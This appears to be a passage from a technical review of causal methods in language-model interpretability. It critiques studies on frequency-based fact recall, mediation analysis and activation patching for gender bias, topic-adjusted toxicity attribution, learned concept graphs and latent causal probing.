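Merullo and colleagues also used the relationship in reverse, to estimate frequencies from a model whose training text is not public. For objects in held-out relations, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. That gives a rough idea of what is in a model's training text, but it is far too imprecise for the 2022 method, in which 13 sentences determined whether Apple or Google appeared most often with Safari. That method would also need estimates for subject–object pairs, and these were barely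 better than always guessing the average.

A newer study, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), measured how often the linear map gives the same answer as the model for 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B. The frequency of the object predicted this agreement better than co-occurrence did, with rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.46. The frequency of the subject had almost no relationship with it (0.14). These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier study's, because the two studies used different scores and different kinds of correlation.

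Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor of how well the linear map works for a relation, and it uses neither counts nor the relation itself. They measured how small changes in a subject's activation affect the next word after the neutral prompt "[name] is known for", and used this to rank the words that the activation promotes. The linear map worked better for relations where the model's eventual answer ranked higher, with a correlation of 0.74. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. They propose that a relation is easy to decode when its answer is among the things the model readily associates with the subject.

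If that is right, prominence could be a confounder. A country's capital is prominent, so people often write about the two together, and they also mention the capital in many other contexts that could shape the country's activation. Raising the co-occurrence count alone might then have less effect than the correlation of 0.82 suggests. Neither team retrained a model to test this.

Larger observational studies have the same limitation. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Model size and the frequency of the topic in training text together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 of the models. *LMEnt* (2025) offers tools for tracing knowledge from training text to activations, and Rohweder and colleagues cite it for the finding that co-occurrence predicts which facts a model acquires but doesn't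 fully explain how it learns them. We can use these relationships to predict which facts a model will probably get right, but not how much its recall would improve if someone added more text about a topic.

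## Can causal graphs correct claims about which parts of a model are responsible?

Causal graphs can describe the inside of a model as well as its training text. In such a graph, the prompt affects components such as attention heads and perceptrons, which affect the output. Researchers estimate how much of the prompt's effect on the output passes through each component, and from this conclude that certain components are responsible for gender bias or toxic language. Some have argued that these conclusions are confounded and that a better graph would correct them.

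### Splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts

Mediation analysis divides a treatment's total effect into a part that passes through a chosen variable, the mediator, and a part that doesn't. For example, a drug may improve patients' health directly but also give them headaches that they take aspirin for, and the aspirin also affects their health. The drug is the treatment and aspirin is the mediator. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt and the mediator is a component's activation.

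Let Y(x, z) be the output when the prompt is x and the researcher sets the component's activation to z. The original prompt x₀ produces the activation z₀, and the changed prompt x₁ produces z₁.

total effect = Y(x₁, z₁) − Y(x₀, z₀)

direct effect = Y(x₁, z₀) − Y(x₀, z₀)

indirect effect = Y(x₀, z₁) − Y(x₀, z₀)

The indirect effect is what activation patching measures, and the causal tracing of facts uses the same formula with a noised prompt as x₀.

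*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to GPT-2. The researchers chose the prompts themselves, so there was no outside common cause to adjust for.

For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", which was 3.1% / 22.4% = 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 31.5% / 2.4% = 13.1. They measured each effect as the change in this ratio divided by its original value, so the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

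Even an unbiased model can have a large total effect. Such a model would give "he" and "she" the same probability after "nurse", a ratio of 1. If its ratio after "man" were also 13.1, the total effect would still be 12.1, because the model has learned to use "he" for a man. A neuron with a large indirect effect may therefore carry ordinary information about the word "man". Replacing "nurse" with "man" also removes the profession, and the patch transfers that difference as well.

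The experiments on attention heads used cleaner pairs, in which only "she" changed to "he". For example, the researchers compared the probabilities of "was screaming" and "was caring" after the prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Patching 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as patching all of them. Vig and colleagues concluded that bias is concentrated in a few components. But many of the other heads reduced the effect when added to the patch, so the 10 heads match the full set partly because opposing effects cancel in the full set.

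The separate effects of the heads added up to roughly their joint effect, with a difference of at most 11.3%. For neurons, the separate effects in GPT-2 small summed to 4.0, while patching all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a longer version of the study, calls this synergy. Some of this gap could come from measuring bias as a ratio. If 100 neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.05, their separate effects of 0.05 sum to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by about 131, an effect of 130. On a logarithmic scale, the separate effects would sum to the joint effect.

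### When a component's effect depends on the others

The indirect effect also depends on the direction of the patch. A researcher can insert the activation from the changed run into the original run, as Vig and colleagues did, or put the original activation back into the changed run. Suppose the changed prompt switches both a component and the rest of the model from 0 to 1, and this raises the output from 0 to 1.

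| When the output is 1 | Effect of inserting the new activation | Effect of restoring the old activation |
|---|---|---|
| Only if both are on | 0 | 1 |
| If either is on | 1 | 0 |

The same component looks either irrelevant or fully responsible, although nothing is confounded. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two measures an interaction:

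interaction = Y(x₁, z₁) − Y(x₀, z₁) − Y(x₁, z₀) + Y(x₀, z₀)

It is 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row. GPT-2 small has components of the second kind, called backup heads, in the task of naming who receives an object. They take over when the usual heads fail, so disabling one in a normal run makes little difference.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction is small if the two prompts produce similar activations or if the later layers respond almost linearly to the change. They use this to explain why the direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total effect in the 2020 study, where the prompts for attention heads differed by one pronoun. Their rankings of heads by the two measures had a correlation of 0.996 for subject–verb agreement and 0.603 for gender bias. For the task of naming the recipient, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A claim about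 which heads matter most can therefore depend on the direction of the patch, and adding a confounder to the graph wouldn't remove that dependence.

### Adding the topic of the conversation

Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, argue that searches for the source of toxic language are confounded. Conversations about politics, for instance, are more likely to become toxic. A component that is active whenever the topic is politics could look responsible for toxicity even if it only represents the topic. Their causal graph therefore includes the topic:

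- topic → prompt
- topic → toxicity of the reply
- prompt → component → toxicity
- prompt → toxicity

They don't edit any activations. Instead, they collect prompts, activations and replies from ordinary runs and use weights to estimate what a patch would have done. Let q be a prompt, q′ another prompt, n the component's activation, x the topic, and y a label that is 1 for a toxic reply and 0 otherwise. The quantity they need is the expected toxicity if the prompt were q but the component behaved as it does for q′:

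μ(q, q′) = E[weight × y | prompt = q]

By Bayes' rule, their formula for the weight is the same as

weight = (f(q) / f(q | x)) × (f(n | q′, x) / f(n | q, x))

where f is a probability density. The ratio f(q) / f(q | x) equals P(x) / P(x | q), so it is back-door adjustment in another form. If a topic makes up half of all conversations but 80% of those with prompts like q, its examples get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The ratio f(n | q′, x) / f(n | q, x) gives more weight to replies in which the component happened to behave as it would for q′. The indirect effect is μ(q, q′) − μ(q, q), averaged over pairs of prompts.

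Fotouhi and colleagues tested this on Bloomz, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The models completed prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection, and GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. To define topics, the researchers turned each prompt into a vector and grouped the vectors into three clusters. Estimating densities for such long vectors gives extreme weights, so they chose the most even weights that would remove the association between the prompts and the other variables. They also clamped the most extreme 5% of values at each end.

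They then plotted the estimated effect of each perceptron, with and without adjustment for topic. The adjusted curves were flatter, especially for Bloomz. They concluded that toxicity is less localised than the unadjusted analysis suggests, because more of the perceptrons contribute to it.

### What the adjustment corrects

The estimator needs cases in which the prompt is q but the component behaves as it does for q′. In an ordinary run, the prompt determines the activations before the reply begins. Unless q and q′ produce the same activation, f(n | q′, x) is zero for every observed case and the formula has no data to use. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that this may violate positivity, so they compress the prompts and activations to 25 numbers each to make different prompts look more alike. The overlap then exists only in the compressed data, and the estimate depends on how they compressed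 it.

Positivity also fails for the topics. The researchers computed each topic from the prompt, so every prompt belongs to exactly one topic cluster. The weights can still be finite because the balancing procedure removes only certain associations and doesn't need the same prompt to appear under two topics.

The arrow from topic to toxicity is also doubtful. A language model gets the topic only from the text it reads, so the topic can't affect the reply once the full prompt is fixed. Topic becomes a confounder here only because the analysis replaces the prompt with a short vector that may leave out some information about the topic.

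The measured topic correlates only weakly with toxicity. The toxicity rates in the three topic clusters were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz, and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% for Phi-3-mini. If the clusters are about equal in size, they explain roughly 0.1% of the variation in toxicity for Bloomz and 0.05% for Phi-3-mini. Removing such a weak influence shouldn't change the results much, so the flatter curves may come from the estimator. Repeating the analysis with three random groups of prompts would test this.

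Three clusters may also be too crude to capture the topics that matter. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) proposes using sparse-autoencoder features to adjust for confounders in text, because older topic models may miss those confounders. More detailed features would measure the topic better but make comparable prompts even rarer.

Fotouhi and colleagues didn't test whether switching off a component reduces toxicity, leaving this to future work. Such a test would also avoid most of the estimator's problems, because editing one activation and rerunning the same prompt keeps the topic the same. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that read both images and text, argues similarly for setting the outputs of attention heads directly instead of ranking the heads by how active they are.

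In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) tested this on small networks with components planted to carry a known effect. Patching found most of these components, even when large but unimportant activations made ranking by activation size unreliable. Asiaee also patched activations from fine-tuned versions of Pythia-410M into the original model, using the same input for both. Patching five components recovered more than 90% of the improvement in the likelihood of correct answers on a general knowledge test and on biomedical questions. To check selectivity, Asiaee measured how much the patches changed performance in other domains.

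However, patching only partly addresses the concern about politics, because an activation from a prompt on another topic can transfer that topic too. A better experiment would patch between pairs of prompts on the same topic, where only one prompt in each pair leads to a toxic reply.

### Graphs learned from activations

In all these studies, and in CausaLM, researchers drew the graph before they measured anything. Two projects from 2026 instead try to learn a graph of concepts from the model. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, start with a sparse autoencoder. They average GPT-2 Medium's activations at layer 12 over all tokens of a prompt and express the result as 13 active features out of 256. They then take the 64 most frequently active features and look for a matrix of weights W that predicts each feature from the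 others:

C ≈ CW

Each row of C holds one prompt's feature activations. The method penalises non-zero weights so that few arrows remain. It also penalises cycles so that no feature can indirectly cause itself. The researchers fitted a separate graph to 300 prompts from each of three reasoning tests, and each graph had 226 to 260 arrows.

An arrow from feature i to feature j therefore means that, across prompts, i helps a linear formula predict j. It can't mean that i causes j while GPT-2 runs, because the autoencoder computes all the features from the same averaged activation. None comes earlier than another, and changing one wouldn't change the rest at that layer. The correlations must come from the prompts, the earlier layers or the autoencoder's rule that exactly 13 features are active. An omitted concept could easily create a false arrow. For example, if legal prompts activate both a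 feature for formal language and a feature for courts, the method may draw an arrow between them.

Meherab and colleagues evaluate the graphs with a "causal fidelity score". They choose 20 features with many outgoing arrows, set each to zero, and measure the average change in the features its arrows point to. The score is the average ratio of this change to the change for a randomly chosen feature, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. Their graphs scored 5.65, compared with 3.38 for a baseline they call ROME-style tracing, 2.48 for choosing the most active features and 1.03 for choosing features at random.

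These figures all come from the fitted graph, not from interventions on GPT-2. The researchers set a feature to zero in the matrix C and recalculate CW without running the model again. Because the formula is linear, the change equals the feature's activation multiplied by the weights of its outgoing arrows. The score therefore measures how strongly the fitted graph connects the chosen features, and selecting features by their number of outgoing arrows almost guarantees a good result. The tracing baseline ranks features by how much their activations vary, so it does not involve tracing either.

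The random features often have no outgoing arrows, and so no effect. Meherab and colleagues replace very small effects with 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero, and limit each ratio to 10. If 52% of the comparisons reached this limit and the chosen features did no better than random ones in the rest, the score would be 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 1 = 5.68. They report that many ratios reached the limit, and describe the score as a lower bound for that reason. A real test would remove a feature at layer 12, run the remaining layers, and check whether the graph correctly predicts which features change there.

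### Graphs built from chains of edited texts

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) builds its graphs from a model's answers about texts rather than its activations. The researchers prompt the model to classify texts and propose concepts that distinguish the classes. For each text, the model then labels each concept with the classes it supports. In a post about symptoms, for example, a headache might support both migraine and sinusitis.

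Ordinary texts contain few combinations of concepts, so the researchers have the model edit them in chains. For example, the model might change "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" to "I feel a strong headache since this morning", which removes sensitivity to light. The researchers keep an edit if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. Otherwise, the model tries again up to five times. Each accepted text becomes the starting point for further edits. An algorithm then infers a graph from the dependencies in the expanded data.

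In these causal graphs, an arrow from one concept to another is supposed to mean that the model's judgement of the first directly affects its judgement of the second, and an arrow to the prediction that the model uses the concept to decide. The researchers built graphs for Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-OSS-20b on three tasks: diagnosing disease, judging the sentiment of film reviews and choosing the better of two answers.

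They had no true graphs to compare with, so they tested how well a concept's direct causes in the graph predict it. For the final classification, predictions from the direct causes were 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the average for the other sets of concepts. That average is easy to beat because some of the other sets contain very few concepts. The test also can't establish the direction of an arrow, because if one concept predicts another, the second usually predicts the first as well.

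Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues also checked whether the graph stopped changing as they added edited texts. It did for Gemini and Qwen, but small differences remained for gpt-OSS. A stable graph can still be wrong, because a persistent bias would affect every version.

The edits are interventions on the text, but the researchers use them as additional data for the algorithm, not to test single arrows. The rule for accepting edits also makes them less suitable as tests, because the researchers would discard an edit if removing one symptom really changed the model's judgement of three others. Concepts with many effects may therefore seem to have fewer effects than they do.

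Omitted concepts can also create false arrows here. Influenza often causes both fever and fatigue, so posts about it tend to mention both. The patient's actual disease isn't in the graph, and the predicted disease can't have arrows going out of it. The algorithm may therefore explain the correlation with an arrow between fever and fatigue, although the model got both from the text. Editing one symptom at a time weakens the correlation, but the original texts contain it, and the model that writes the edits may also associate the two symptoms.

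Because the graph allows no arrows leaving the prediction, it also can't show the diagnosis influencing the symptoms. The model might settle on migraine first and then describe each symptom to fit that answer, but the graph would still show the symptoms causing the diagnosis. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's reports about its own reasoning may not be faithful. Researchers could test an arrow by editing the activations for a single concept in one run and checking whether the diagnosis changes as the graph predicts.

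### Separating the probe from the model

A causal graph is easier to defend if the researchers wrote the program that generated the data. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, trained a language model with 350 million parameters on a million examples of a robot moving around an 8 × 8 grid. Each example gave the robot's starting state, its final state and 6 to 10 actions, such as "move" or "turn right". The text never showed the states in between, and the researchers wanted to know whether the model's activations encoded them.

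A probe's accuracy alone can't show whether a language model has learned the robot's states, because the probe may learn to work them out from information about the robot's actions. In Jin and Rinard's causal graph, the robot's rules affect the probe's accuracy through the text that trained the model, the labels that train the probe, and the labels that test it. Only the first of these paths reflects what the model has learned.

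Let acc(A, B) be the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on the states under rules B, when the language model learned from text generated under rules A. If M is the true set of rules and M′ an alternative, the effect that passes through the model is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Measuring this directly would require training a second language model under M′. Jin and Rinard instead keep the model and train a second probe on the states that the alternative rules would have produced:

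acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

This replacement is safe if acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M), because the measured difference then can't exceed the effect they want to estimate. They also require acc(M′, M′) to be at least as large as acc(M, M), so that the conclusion doesn't depend on which rules count as the true ones. For M′, they swapped the meanings of the moving and turning actions, so that "turn right" might turn the robot left. The two sets of rules are equally hard to learn, so both conditions hold.

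The correction changed which states the model seemed to encode best. The table gives approximate figures for the largest probe, a small neural network, at the end of training. During training, the model could have seen states reached after 6 to 10 actions as final states, but never states reached after fewer or more actions.

| States | Probe accuracy | Part attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|
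| After 6 to 10 actions | 51% | 15 points |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions | 58% | 7 points |

Raw accuracy is higher for the states the model never saw, but less of it comes from what the model learned. For those states, the probe reaches about 51% even under the wrong rules. The corrected figure was above zero for every probe tested, including a linear one, so the model encodes something about the states it never saw.

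The method requires an alternative world in which the text would have been different. Jin and Rinard note that such a world is hard to imagine for many linguistic concepts; for example, it is unclear what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb. They also measure only what the activations encode, not whether the model uses them to choose the robot's next action.
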